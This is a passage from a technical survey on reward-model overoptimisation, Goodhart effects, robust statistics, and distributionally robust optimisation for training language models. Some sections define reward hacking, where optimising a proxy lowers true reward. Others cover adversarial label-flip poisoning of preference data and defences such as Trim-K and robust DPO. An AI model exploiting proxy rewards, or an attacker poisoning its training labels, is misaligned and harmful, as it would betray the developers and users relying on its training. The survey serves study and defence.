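d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, the whole gain would therefore be gone at about n = 5 million. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

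The optimizer's curse with independent normal errors would explain why the target value rises but not why it then falls. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), which is proportional to d, and its target value grows in proportion too. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the fall comes from errors that depend on the target, though they do not rule out heavy tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

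With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked and declined at a higher KL divergence than with best-of-n. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at about the same divergence as smaller ones. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same shape for direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

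Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

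Their theory treats the answers as independent normal draws and allows a KL divergence of at most K. The gain in target value is then at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the target and p is the share of recorded answers that could serve as replies to a new prompt. Beyond a divergence of roughly log(pM), the data cannot support further gains. If p were 1%, then 30,000 comparisons would justify choosing among about 800 answers, and ten times as many comparisons would justify about 8,000. But p is a stylised quantity that nobody has measured.

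The bound also implies diminishing returns from more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. In the experiment with the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained 57.1%. The first two are too close to show which is the better fit. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M when there was no label noise.

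These peaks show what a developer could achieve by stopping at exactly the right n, but finding that n in practice requires true ratings. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training a new one, so their results cover milder changes than full reinforcement learning. The gold model may also share the proxies' errors.

### Proxies that correlate until someone optimises them

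The rare 10-point error leads to overoptimisation, but the winner is still worth more than a random candidate. Selection can become harmful if the candidates with the bonus are also worth 5 points less but score the same as before. The correlation between proxy and target is then 0.89, and the best of 100 candidates is worth 1.8 on average, but the best of 1,000 is worth −1.8.

In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed reserving the term "reward hacking" for cases like this. Their definition requires that the proxy and target be positively correlated under the reference policy, and that optimising the proxy produce a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. This distinguishes a proxy that was never useful from one that seemed useful until it was optimised. By this definition, the harmless version of the bonus never causes reward hacking at any n, although it can waste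 most of the possible gain.

The starting correlation does provide a guarantee when the policy stays close to the reference. Rescale proxy and target to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation. The proxy then equals ρ times the target plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the target. A new policy can shift the average of the remainder by at most √χ², where χ² is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy. It follows that

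gain in target ≥ [gain in proxy − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²] / ρ.

With the harmless bonus, selecting the best of 1,000 candidates raises the proxy by 7.3 standard deviations, and χ² is about 499. The formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.6 in the target, and the actual gain is 1.4. With 3,000 candidates, the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees a gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. For a system that acts over many steps, they compare how often the two policies reach each situation, since a small change in individual actions can lead to entirely new situations. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying KL divergence to these frequencies would not fix its weakness with heavy tails.

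### When to stop

Overoptimisation can occur without any random error, and Jacek Karwowski and colleagues gave a geometric explanation of this in 2024. In reinforcement learning, a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable frequencies form a shape with flat sides. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a side, and then along that side.

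Suppose an agent spends a share x of its time on task A and y on task B, and idles for the rest. The proxy reward is 3x + 2y and the true reward is x + 2y. The agent starts idle and follows the steepest increase in the proxy until it has no idle time left, at x = 0.6 and y = 0.4. The true reward has then risen from 0 to 1.4. The agent can now raise the proxy only by moving time from B to A. When all its time is on A, the proxy has risen from 2.6 to 3, and the true reward has fallen from 1.4 to 1.

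Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this picture. A step improves the true reward if it makes an angle of less than 90° with it. If the developers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, a step at an angle φ to the proxy is sure to improve the true reward when φ + θ is below 90°. In the example, θ is about 30°. While the agent still has idle time, φ is 0°, so training can continue. Along the edge, φ is 79°, which brings the sum above 90°, so the rule stops training exactly where the true reward peaks.

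The rule is cautious because it has to be safe for every true reward within the angle. If the true reward were 3x + 0.3y, which is also within 30° of the proxy, spending all the time on task A would raise the true reward from 1.9 to 3, but the rule would still stop at the edge. The rule also requires a value for θ, which language model developers have no established way to obtain without true ratings.

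Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. The rare 10-point error supports the first claim. Best-of-100 has a 90% chance of including no faulty candidate, so a test at that level would usually reveal nothing about what happens at 1,000. Maier and colleagues go further and regard the strong form of Goodhart's law as the plausible default. The theorems do not establish that, because the outcome depends on tails and dependence that few people have measured.

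Selecting less strictly limits the overestimate, even when we don't know where the errors are. Demski and Garrabrant describe a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a trusted distribution. If the size of the proxy's error averages at most c over that distribution, the quantilizer overestimates the value of its choice by at most c/f on average. With the rare 10-point error, c is 0.01. On average, a random pick from the top 1% is worth 2.4 and overestimated by 1 point, while a pick from the top 0.1% is worth about 0 and overestimated by 10. Choosing f well requires an estimate of c, but a sample of 500 answers would more often than not contain no faulty answer.

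## Robust estimation from contaminated data

A reward model can overrate a bad answer because some of the comparisons it learned from were wrong. Raters misread questions, click the wrong button or, occasionally, sabotage the data. Robust statistics offers methods for samples in which most observations are sound and the rest could be anything.

Peter Huber proposed the standard model of such a sample in 1964:

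F = (1 − ε)G + εH.

A fraction 1 − ε of the observations comes from the distribution of interest, G, which Huber took to be normal. The remaining fraction, ε, comes from an arbitrary distribution H. The analyst may know ε roughly, but does not know H or which observations came from it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this problem, in which the data are contaminated before the analyst makes a decision, with protecting against changes in the distribution after the decision.

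Even mild contamination makes the mean less efficient. According to the survey *Robust Estimation*, if 10% of observations come from a normal distribution with three times the usual standard deviation, the mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, so the best available estimator would be as precise with about 70% as many observations.

### One wild value in a small sample

If someone records the 12 in the sample 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 as 120, the mean rises from 10 to 31.6, while the median stays at 10. A common rule drops any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, but it would keep the 120. The error raises the standard deviation to 49, so the 120 lies only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean.

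The influence function measures how much a small amount of contamination at a point x changes an estimate. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) defines it as the derivative of the estimate with respect to ε, at ε = 0, when all the contamination is at x. The contaminated mean is (1 − ε)μ + εx, so its influence function is x − μ, which is unbounded. In the sample above, where the clean mean is 10, a value of 120 has an influence of 110.

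The median moves only far enough to leave half the data on each side. Its influence function is 1/(2f) for x above the median and −1/(2f) for x below it, where f is the density at the median. For a standard normal distribution, these values are about ±1.25. If 1% of the data is at 1,000, the mean moves by 10 and the median by 0.013. If that 1% is at one million, the mean moves by 10,000 and the median still moves by 0.013.

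The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that, if corrupted, can move an estimate arbitrarily far. One bad value is enough to do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/5 for five numbers and close to zero for a large sample. The median of the five numbers stays within the range of the good values when two are bad, but not when three are, and its breakdown point approaches 1/2 as the sample grows. No estimator that shifts along with the data can have a higher breakdown point in large samples, because if half the values cluster in one place and half in another, it is impossible to tell from the data which cluster is the contamination.

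### Huber's loss and the minimax theorem

The median pays for its protection with lower precision. On clean normal data, its variance is 57% larger than the mean's. Huber's estimator is a compromise that minimises the sum of

ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ k, and k|t| − k²/2 otherwise,

where t is the gap between an observation and the estimate. The loss is squared error for nearby observations and grows in a straight line for distant ones, so no observation pulls harder than one at distance k. With k = 3, the wild value in the sample pulls with a force of 3 and the other four values pull with their full distances. The estimate T solves (8 + 9 + 10 + 11) − 4T + 3 = 0, which gives 10.25. A very large k gives the mean, and a k near zero gives the median. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that estimators of this kind also have a breakdown point of 1/2.

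His minimax theorem shows how to choose k. As Donoho and Montanari (2015) write it,

min over ψ, max over F, of V(ψ, F) = 1/I(F*).

Here ψ is the derivative of the loss, V is the estimator's large-sample variance, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one can estimate a distribution's centre from data. F* is the contaminated distribution with the least information. It is normal in the middle with exponential tails, and Huber's estimator is its maximum likelihood estimator. With 10% contamination, the best k is 1.14 standard deviations, which keeps the variance to at most 1.49 times the mean's variance on clean data. The worst case is 1.94 times that baseline for the median and unlimited for the mean.

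The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the spread of the good data and that the contamination is symmetric, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. But sabotage usually pushes values in one direction. If 10% of the values lie far above the rest, the median of standard normal data ends up 0.14 too high, however large the sample. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) extended Huber's approach to this case by minimising a combination of variance and bias. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that consistent estimation is impossible when the contaminated share stays constant as the sample grows, so no method can remove the bias entirely.

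### Thousands of features

A reward model's last layer uses thousands of features (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama, according to Liu and colleagues). With that many independent standard normal features, a typical point lies about √4,096 = 64 units from the centre, so an outlier can lie 64 units away in a single direction without looking unusually distant. If 1% of the points lie there together, they shift the mean by 0.64. Taking the median of each feature separately can be worse under heavier contamination. If 10% of the data are outliers, they can shift every median by 0.14, for a combined error of 0.14 × 64, or about 9.

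Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, showed that various methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have a breakdown point of at most 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions, or about 0.02% for 4,096 features. Better estimators existed, but nobody could compute them quickly in many dimensions.

From 2016, Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues developed fast algorithms whose error does not have to grow with the number of dimensions. One method uses variance to find outliers. The cluster of outliers shifts the mean by only 0.64, but it raises the variance in its direction from 1 to about 42. The algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance, removes points far out along it, and repeats until no direction has unusually large variance. Any outliers that remain cannot shift the mean much, because a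 large shift would have raised the variance. The analyst has to know roughly what variance uncontaminated data should have.

The approach extends to regression. *RobustLDS* (2026) describes a 2023 algorithm whose error is of order ε, the fraction of data that is contaminated, if the explanatory variables are independent standard normals. With d features, the algorithm needs about d/ε² observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 4,096 features, that is about 400,000 observations at 10% contamination and 40 million at 1%.

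### Wrong labels in preference data

Suppose a rater marks a 250-word answer as better than a 200-word one that most users would find more useful. The dataset contains the same entry whether the rater clicked the wrong button, gave credit for length itself, or needed the extra detail. The comparison is an outlier in the first case, a result of the rater's bias in the second, and a minority preference in the third.

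Random mistakes are the easiest to correct. If raters reverse each label with probability ε, a true win rate of p becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p. An answer with a reward two points higher than its rival's should win 88% of comparisons, but with ε = 0.2 it wins only 73%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels estimates a gap of about one point. The better answer still ranks first, but the trained policy favours it less than it should.

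Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss to undo this effect. Let L be the DPO loss for the recorded label and L′ the loss for the opposite label. They minimise

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, let A be the loss with the true label and B the loss with the false one. The numerator averages

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)A − εB] + ε[(1 − ε)B − εA] = (1 − 2ε)A,

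so the corrected loss averages A, as it would with perfect labels. For policies that are log-linear in known features, the bound on the estimation error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). This factor is 5 when raters reverse 40% of labels, and it takes 25 times as many comparisons to make up for it. The proof assumes that the developers know ε and that mistakes are unrelated to the answers. A rater who favours long answers violates the second assumption.

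*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) presents Hölder-DPO, which reduces the influence of implausible labels instead of correcting for a known error rate. Let g be the model's implicit reward for the recorded winner minus that for the recorded loser. In ordinary DPO, a comparison has a weight of 1/(1 + e^g). As g becomes very negative, this weight levels off, much as in Huber's loss, but it does not fall. Hölder-DPO multiplies the weight in the influence function by p^γ, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice.

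| Gap g | Weight in DPO | Weight in Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 (model agrees with the label) | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 (model is undecided) | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| −2 (model disagrees) | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| −5 (model strongly disagrees) | 0.99 | 0.00004 |

Fujisawa and colleagues reversed 40% of the preference labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model with each of three methods. GPT-4 chose the model's answer over the dataset's preferred answer 63.1% of the time after training with Hölder-DPO, 58.0% with DPO, and 57.4% with the noise-corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues.

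Hölder-DPO can also flag suspect labels. In a film review task with 40% of labels reversed, 93% of the pairs it flagged at γ = 2 had actually been reversed, but it estimated that only 24% of labels were bad. At γ = 6 the estimate rose to 41%, but the share of flagged pairs that had been reversed fell to 83%.

On Anthropic's HH dataset of human comparisons, with no errors added, the method estimated that about 25% of labels were wrong. Removing the suspect pairs raised GPT-4's ratings of every method tested. But the flagged pairs often involved requests that a model should refuse, and both answers supplied the information. When both answers are unacceptable, the label may reflect an arbitrary choice rather than a mistake. The theory assumes that an accurate model would give wrong labels almost no probability, so it doesn't allow for comparisons that are nearly even. The method also gives little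 weight to a sincere minority preference if the model assigns it a low probability, and higher ratings from GPT-4 would not show that this preference had been lost.

### Defending against an attacker

An attacker can choose which labels to reverse, so corrections for random mistakes no longer apply. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban et al., 2024) considers an attacker who can alter any share ε of the comparisons, including the features of the answers. Its simplest method fits the reward to the 1 − ε share of the data that the reward explains best, alternating between refitting the reward and reselecting the data. If the data cover all the features well, the bound on the policy's regret grows almost in proportion to ε. Under weaker coverage, it grows with √ε or even ε^(1/4), which are 0.1 and 0.32 at 1% corruption.

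Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, do not try to identify the false labels. For a log-linear policy, reversing a label changes that pair's contribution to the gradient by βv, where v is the difference between the two answers' features. The size of this change does not depend on the policy's parameters or on which answer the label favours, so developers can calculate it before training. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest changes. For any attack on at most K of N labels, the gradient then differs from the one on clean data by at most

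the error from removing good pairs + Kδ/(N − K),

where δ is the largest change among the remaining pairs. If training stays within a bounded region, this also limits how far the attack can move the policy.

One test of Trim-K used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with fixed text features instead of a full language model, and reversed 30% of the labels. The measure was the KL divergence from a policy trained on the clean data. When the attack targeted the pairs with the largest changes, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This attack suits Trim-K, which removes those pairs. When the attacker chose reversals to steer the policy towards a particular goal, trimming with an added penalty on parameter changes gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. With smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

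Robust methods can also perform worse than standard ones when the labels are clean. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained models to write reward functions for allocating health workers. On clean labels, plain DPO had a win rate of 55.0%, and two robust versions had 40.0% and 35.3%. At a noise level of 0.3, plain DPO fell to 45.0%, while the robust versions reached 54.8% and 63.9%.

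### When most raters share the error

Contamination models shaped the usual strategy of robust statistics, which *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) describes as identifying the cases from the minority component and giving them less weight. This helps only if the majority is sound. Suppose that 90% of the wordy assistant's raters give the usual extra credit for length and the other 10% score only the answer's worth to the user. The median score then includes the full extra credit and is highest at 250 words, while the mean score, 4.9ℓ − ℓ², is highest at 245. The median, which is the robust estimate, leads to a length slightly further from the best one, 200 words, because the careful raters don't affect it.

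If all raters reward flattery or length, robust and ordinary fits both reproduce that bias. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) simulated a biased rater by reversing labels so that shorter answers won more often, and its method beat other robust methods. But such an experiment measures success against the original labels, which it treats as correct, and a dataset whose raters were biased from the start has no trusted labels to measure against.

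A robust estimator can also discard genuine preferences. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant helps users on average, but the median effect is a loss of 1 point. The low-income students who benefit look like outliers, though nothing is wrong with their data.

Most records can contain errors even when each rater is usually right. If a form has 20 items and raters get each one wrong 5% of the time, independently, 64% of the forms will contain at least one error. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* shows that standard robust methods can fail on such data because they treat each record as wholly good or wholly bad.

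### Information that identifies the error

Developers can get around the majority requirement if they have information beyond the labels, most directly a small set of trusted ratings. Suppose they collect 100 trusted ratings of 100-word answers and 100 of 200-word answers, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Comparing these with plentiful ordinary ratings gives an estimate of the raters' bonus per hundred words, with a standard error of 0.28 points. After subtracting the estimated bonus, the typical error in the chosen length would be about 14 words instead of 50. This method requires 200 expensive ratings, a bias that grows linearly with length, and developers who thought to check length.

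Repeated ratings are cheaper but provide less information. If one answer in each pair is clearly better and two raters err independently, they disagree on 32% of pairs whether each errs 20% or 80% of the time, so the developers still have to assume that most ratings are right. If each rater errs 20% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only 6% of the time, at five times the cost. But when the worse answer is longer and each rater has an 80% chance of choosing it, the majority is wrong 94% of the time.

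Knowing which raters are reliable also helps. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) studies data in which each observation has its own probability of being corrupt, and shows that rough upper limits on these probabilities are enough for its guarantees. If errors are random and the two items in a pair are similar in quality, the information in a label is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. One hundred labels with a 5% error rate therefore carry nine times as much information as 900 labels with a 45% error rate. Developers can often estimate raters' error rates from their past labels, but only if they have correct answers to compare those labels with.

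Accounting for minority preferences requires knowing who the raters are and what they need. Developers can then fit a separate reward for each group instead of treating smaller groups' preferences as errors. Dividing the same comparisons equally among ten groups makes each group's standard errors about three times as large. Developers must also decide how much weight to give each group in the final policy, and collecting more ratings cannot settle that question.

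## Distributionally robust optimisation

Robust estimation deals with data that went wrong before anyone used them. Sound data can also mislead, if later cases come from a different distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares for this by choosing the decision x that solves

min over x, max over Q in 𝒜, of E_Q[ℓ(x, Z)].

Here Z is the uncertain outcome, ℓ is the loss, and the ambiguity set 𝒜 contains every distribution Q that the analyst wants protection against. If 𝒜 contains a single distribution, DRO reduces to minimising expected loss. If it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, only the worst outcome matters. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes DRO as a blend of these two older approaches.

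### Three kinds of ambiguity set

Kuhn and colleagues trace distributionally robust optimisation to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Suppose a newspaper costs $1 and sells for $4, unsold copies are worthless, and demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Scarf's solution is to order about 112 copies, which guarantees an expected profit of at least about $265 whatever the shape of the demand distribution. In the worst case for that order, demand is 88 with probability 75% and 135 with probability 25%. A newsvendor who assumed normal demand would order 113 or 114. If demand is normal, Scarf's order lowers expected profit by less than 20 cents.

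Distributions with the same mean and variance can have very different shapes, and plenty of data can show that some of them are implausible. In the 2010s, researchers therefore turned to sets that contain every distribution within a chosen distance, called the radius, of a reference distribution. The reference is usually the distribution of the observed data.

The KL divergence is one such measure of distance. Another is the Wasserstein distance, which, if two distributions are pictured as piles of sand, is the average distance the sand must move to turn one pile into the other. The choice of measure matters for the wordy assistant, whose raters compared only answers of 50 to 150 words. Suppose those lengths were evenly spread, and a developer wants protection in case users see 500-word answers.

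| Ambiguity set | What it allows | Largest possible share of 500-word answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same mean and variance | Any shape | 0.5% |
| KL divergence up to r | More or less weight on lengths already in the data | 0%, whatever r is |
| Wasserstein distance up to 2 words | New lengths, with an average change of 2 words | 0.6% |

A KL set therefore gives no protection against kinds of answer that are absent from the reference distribution.

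### The worst distribution in a KL set

Let P be the reference distribution, and let the set contain every Q with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ r. The derivation starts from an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for any bounded function f:

KL(Q ‖ P) ≥ E_Q[f] − log E_P[e^f].

Choose f = ℓ/τ for some positive number τ, multiply by τ and rearrange. For every Q in the set,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ τr + τ log E_P[e^(ℓ/τ)].

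This limit holds for every τ, so the best one comes from minimising the right-hand side over τ. To see that some distribution reaches it, take

Q*(z) = P(z) e^(ℓ(z)/τ) / E_P[e^(ℓ/τ)].

For this distribution, log(Q*/P) equals ℓ/τ minus a constant, so the first inequality becomes an equality. If τ is chosen so that KL(Q* ‖ P) = r, Q* has the highest expected loss in the set. We obtain this worst distribution by multiplying the probability of each outcome under P by exp(ℓ/τ) and normalising. The formula has the same form as the solution for KL-penalised reward training, with the loss in place of the reward and τ in place of β.

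Suppose a decision leads to a loss of 10 with probability 0.1 and no loss otherwise, so its expected loss is 1. With a radius of 0.41, τ is about 5. The bad event gains a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 relative to the good one, and its probability rises to

0.1 × 7.4 / (0.1 × 7.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.45.

The worst expected loss is therefore about 4.5. If the alternative is a certain loss of 2, ordinary minimisation selects the gamble and DRO selects the certain loss. The choice switches at a radius of only 0.044, where the probability of the bad event can reach 0.2.

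### The link to regularisation

Regularisation adds a penalty to the average loss to stop a model from fitting its data too closely. Several common penalties turn out to be forms of DRO. For a small KL radius, write the ratio Q/P as 1 + w, where w averages zero under P. The KL divergence is then about half the variance of w. The rise in expected loss is the covariance of w and ℓ, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. The worst expected loss is therefore approximately

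E_P[ℓ] + √(2r · Var_P(ℓ)),

so DRO penalises decisions whose losses vary a lot. In the example, the standard deviation of the loss is 3. At a radius of 0.02 the formula gives 1.60, close to the exact value of 1.65. At 0.41 it gives 3.7 instead of 4.5, because the approximation works only for small sets.

Wasserstein sets lead to penalties on a model's coefficients. In a linear regression with absolute error |y − θx|, moving x by a distance d changes the error by at most |θ|d, so if the adversary may move x by δ on average, the worst expected error is the ordinary one plus δ|θ|. With several explanatory variables, the extra term becomes δ times a norm of the coefficients. Blanchet and colleagues review such results, including one that exactly recovers a version of the lasso, a regression method that penalises large coefficients.

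Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that if future cases do follow the reference distribution, DRO with a radius of order 1/n adds a bias comparable to the sampling error without reducing the variance. They see its advantages in problems with little data relative to the model's complexity, and in problems where average squared error is not the only concern.

### Cleaning the past or preparing for the future

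Blanchet and colleagues distinguish DRO from robust statistics by who moves first in a game between the statistician and an adversary. In robust statistics, the adversary first corrupts the data. The statistician can then reasonably be optimistic and look for a clean dataset that might lie behind the corrupted one and that the model fits well. This means minimising over both the estimate and the possible corrections to the data. In DRO, the statistician moves first, and the adversary then picks the distribution of future cases. The statistician therefore has to be pessimistic and minimise the maximum loss the adversary can cause.

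The two approaches can treat the same observation in opposite ways. With squared error and the earlier sample of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 120, a statistician who may discard one value discards the 120 and estimates 9.5. A statistician who guards against any reweighting of the five values chooses 64, halfway between the extremes, because the adversary could put all the weight on either one. The data alone do not show whether the 120 is a typing error, which would make 64 absurd, or a rare but real event that might become common, in which case 9.5 could be disastrous.

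*Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sand-moving idea to build an optimistic estimator, which may move observations within a budget before fitting the model. The penalty for moving a point by a distance d grows more slowly than d, for example as √d. The penalty is then about 10.5 for moving the 120 to 10, and 110 for moving 110 points by one unit each, so the method tends to correct a few distant points and leave the rest alone. With a squared penalty, the figure for the single long move would be 12,100, and in the paper's illustration the method shifted good and bad points alike. On option prices, the estimator reduced the average percentage error by 6.3% compared with baseline methods.

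### Why a robust classifier can be the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, showed that in classification, minimising the worst-case error rate over a KL set or another divergence set can select the same classifier as minimising the ordinary error rate. When the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the adversary does best by shifting weight from correct cases to mistakes, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate and the radius. At a KL radius of 0.41, a classifier that errs on 10% of cases has a worst-case error rate of 45%, and one that errs on 5% has a worst-case rate of 34%. Whichever classifier makes fewer mistakes on the reference distribution also has the lower worst-case rate, unless both worst-case rates have reached 100%.

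Developers train on a surrogate loss, but this does not remove the problem. With a calibrated surrogate and a classifier that can take any form, robust training still leads to the best classifier for the training distribution. For restricted families of classifiers, Hu and colleagues proved that a solution of the robust problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss. A steeper loss gives more influence to badly misclassified examples, some of which have wrong labels. In regression, where training and testing usually use the same loss, the steeper loss can protect against shifts, but it also makes the fit more sensitive to outliers.

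Hu and colleagues attribute the result partly to the adversary's freedom to reweight each example separately. They recommend structured sets, in which the adversary can change only the proportions of groups of examples. Two classifiers with the same overall error rate can then have very different worst cases, because one may concentrate its mistakes in a single group.

### Training for the worst group

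Group DRO minimises the highest average loss among several predefined groups. This is equivalent to protecting against every mixture of the groups, because no mixture can have a higher average loss than its worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on three tasks with misleading cues. In Waterbirds, the network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land. In CelebA, it must recognise blond hair, which few men in the data have. In MultiNLI, it must judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are common in contradictions.

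During training, their algorithm multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of the group's loss, so groups that do badly have more influence on updates to the network. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual regularisation | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, usual regularisation | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
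| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With the usual regularisation, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two tasks. The networks were large enough to classify almost every training example correctly, including those in the rare groups. No group had a high training loss, so the adversary had almost nothing to exploit, and the failures appeared only on new examples. Stopping early prevented the networks from fitting every example, so doing better on one group meant doing worse on another. Ordinary training then did poorly on the rare groups, and group DRO did better on them. A strong penalty on the network's weights had a similar effect on the two image tasks but did not help on MultiNLI. Average accuracy was 1 to 4 percentage points lower for group DRO with early stopping than for ordinary training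 with the usual regularisation.

A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. After a wider search over settings, this gave worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far below group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% for ordinary training. Equal sampling does not adjust for how hard each group is. Sagawa and colleagues also constructed a case with a non-convex loss in which no fixed set of weights gives the robust solution.

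Three papers from 2026 apply group DRO to newer problems. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* groups prompts by difficulty, because frequent or easy prompts can dominate an ordinary average. *RobustDebias* uses DRO to reduce bias in language models, and its groups include sentences that contain gendered or religious terms. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* groups patients by the combination of medical tests their doctors ordered, because doctors' ordering habits may change.

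Wrong labels can mislead group DRO when the groups are based on difficulty. If the answer key is wrong for 30% of the questions in one group, even a perfect model has an error rate of 30% there. Group DRO would then concentrate on that group and ignore any other group with an error rate below 30%, because the adversary selects groups by their error rate, whether the errors come from neglect or bad labels. Cao and Li (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, give an efficient algorithm that addresses both problems. Its worst-group loss stays within a constant factor of the best possible, even with arbitrary label noise. The guarantee covers only a single artificial neuron, though Cao and Li report that a training update based on the algorithm "shows promise" in language-model pre-training.

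### Choosing the radius

A common criticism of DRO is that its answer depends on a radius that analysts find hard to justify. If sampling error is the only concern, statistical theory can guide the choice, because for KL sets a radius of about 1.92/n gives a 95% confidence interval for the expected loss in large samples. With 100 observations the radius is 0.019, and the probability of the bad event in the earlier example can rise from 0.10 to about 0.16. The gamble's worst expected loss is then 1.6, still below the certain loss of 2. A radius of 0.41 corresponds to about five observations, so an analyst who uses it with 100 must be guarding against something other than sampling error.

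Wasserstein sets are harder to calibrate. A natural rule is to choose a radius large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with high probability. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that with n samples in d dimensions, this radius shrinks only as n^(−1/d). With ten variables, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. As a remedy, the paper uses known causes and effects among the variables to break the data into separate sources of noise, then estimates the distribution of each one.

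Other work relaxes the rule that the set must contain the true distribution. Blanchet and colleagues describe a method that requires only that some distribution in the set lead to the same best parameter as the true one, which allows a much smaller radius. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) calls the usual theoretical radius safe but not necessarily tight, and learns one from the data instead. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) picks the radius by checking how often the worst-case loss is at least as large as the average loss on batches of data. A set whose radius passes this check need not contain the true distribution.

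These methods use existing data, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how much the world will change after deployment. Blanchet and colleagues accept that the radius then depends partly on the decision maker's attitude to risk, not only on statistics. An analyst can still report the radius at which the decision changes. In the gamble, that radius is a KL divergence of 0.044, which corresponds to the bad event being twice as likely as in the data. People can discuss that change in likelihood more easily than a KL divergence.

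### When the worst case is implausible

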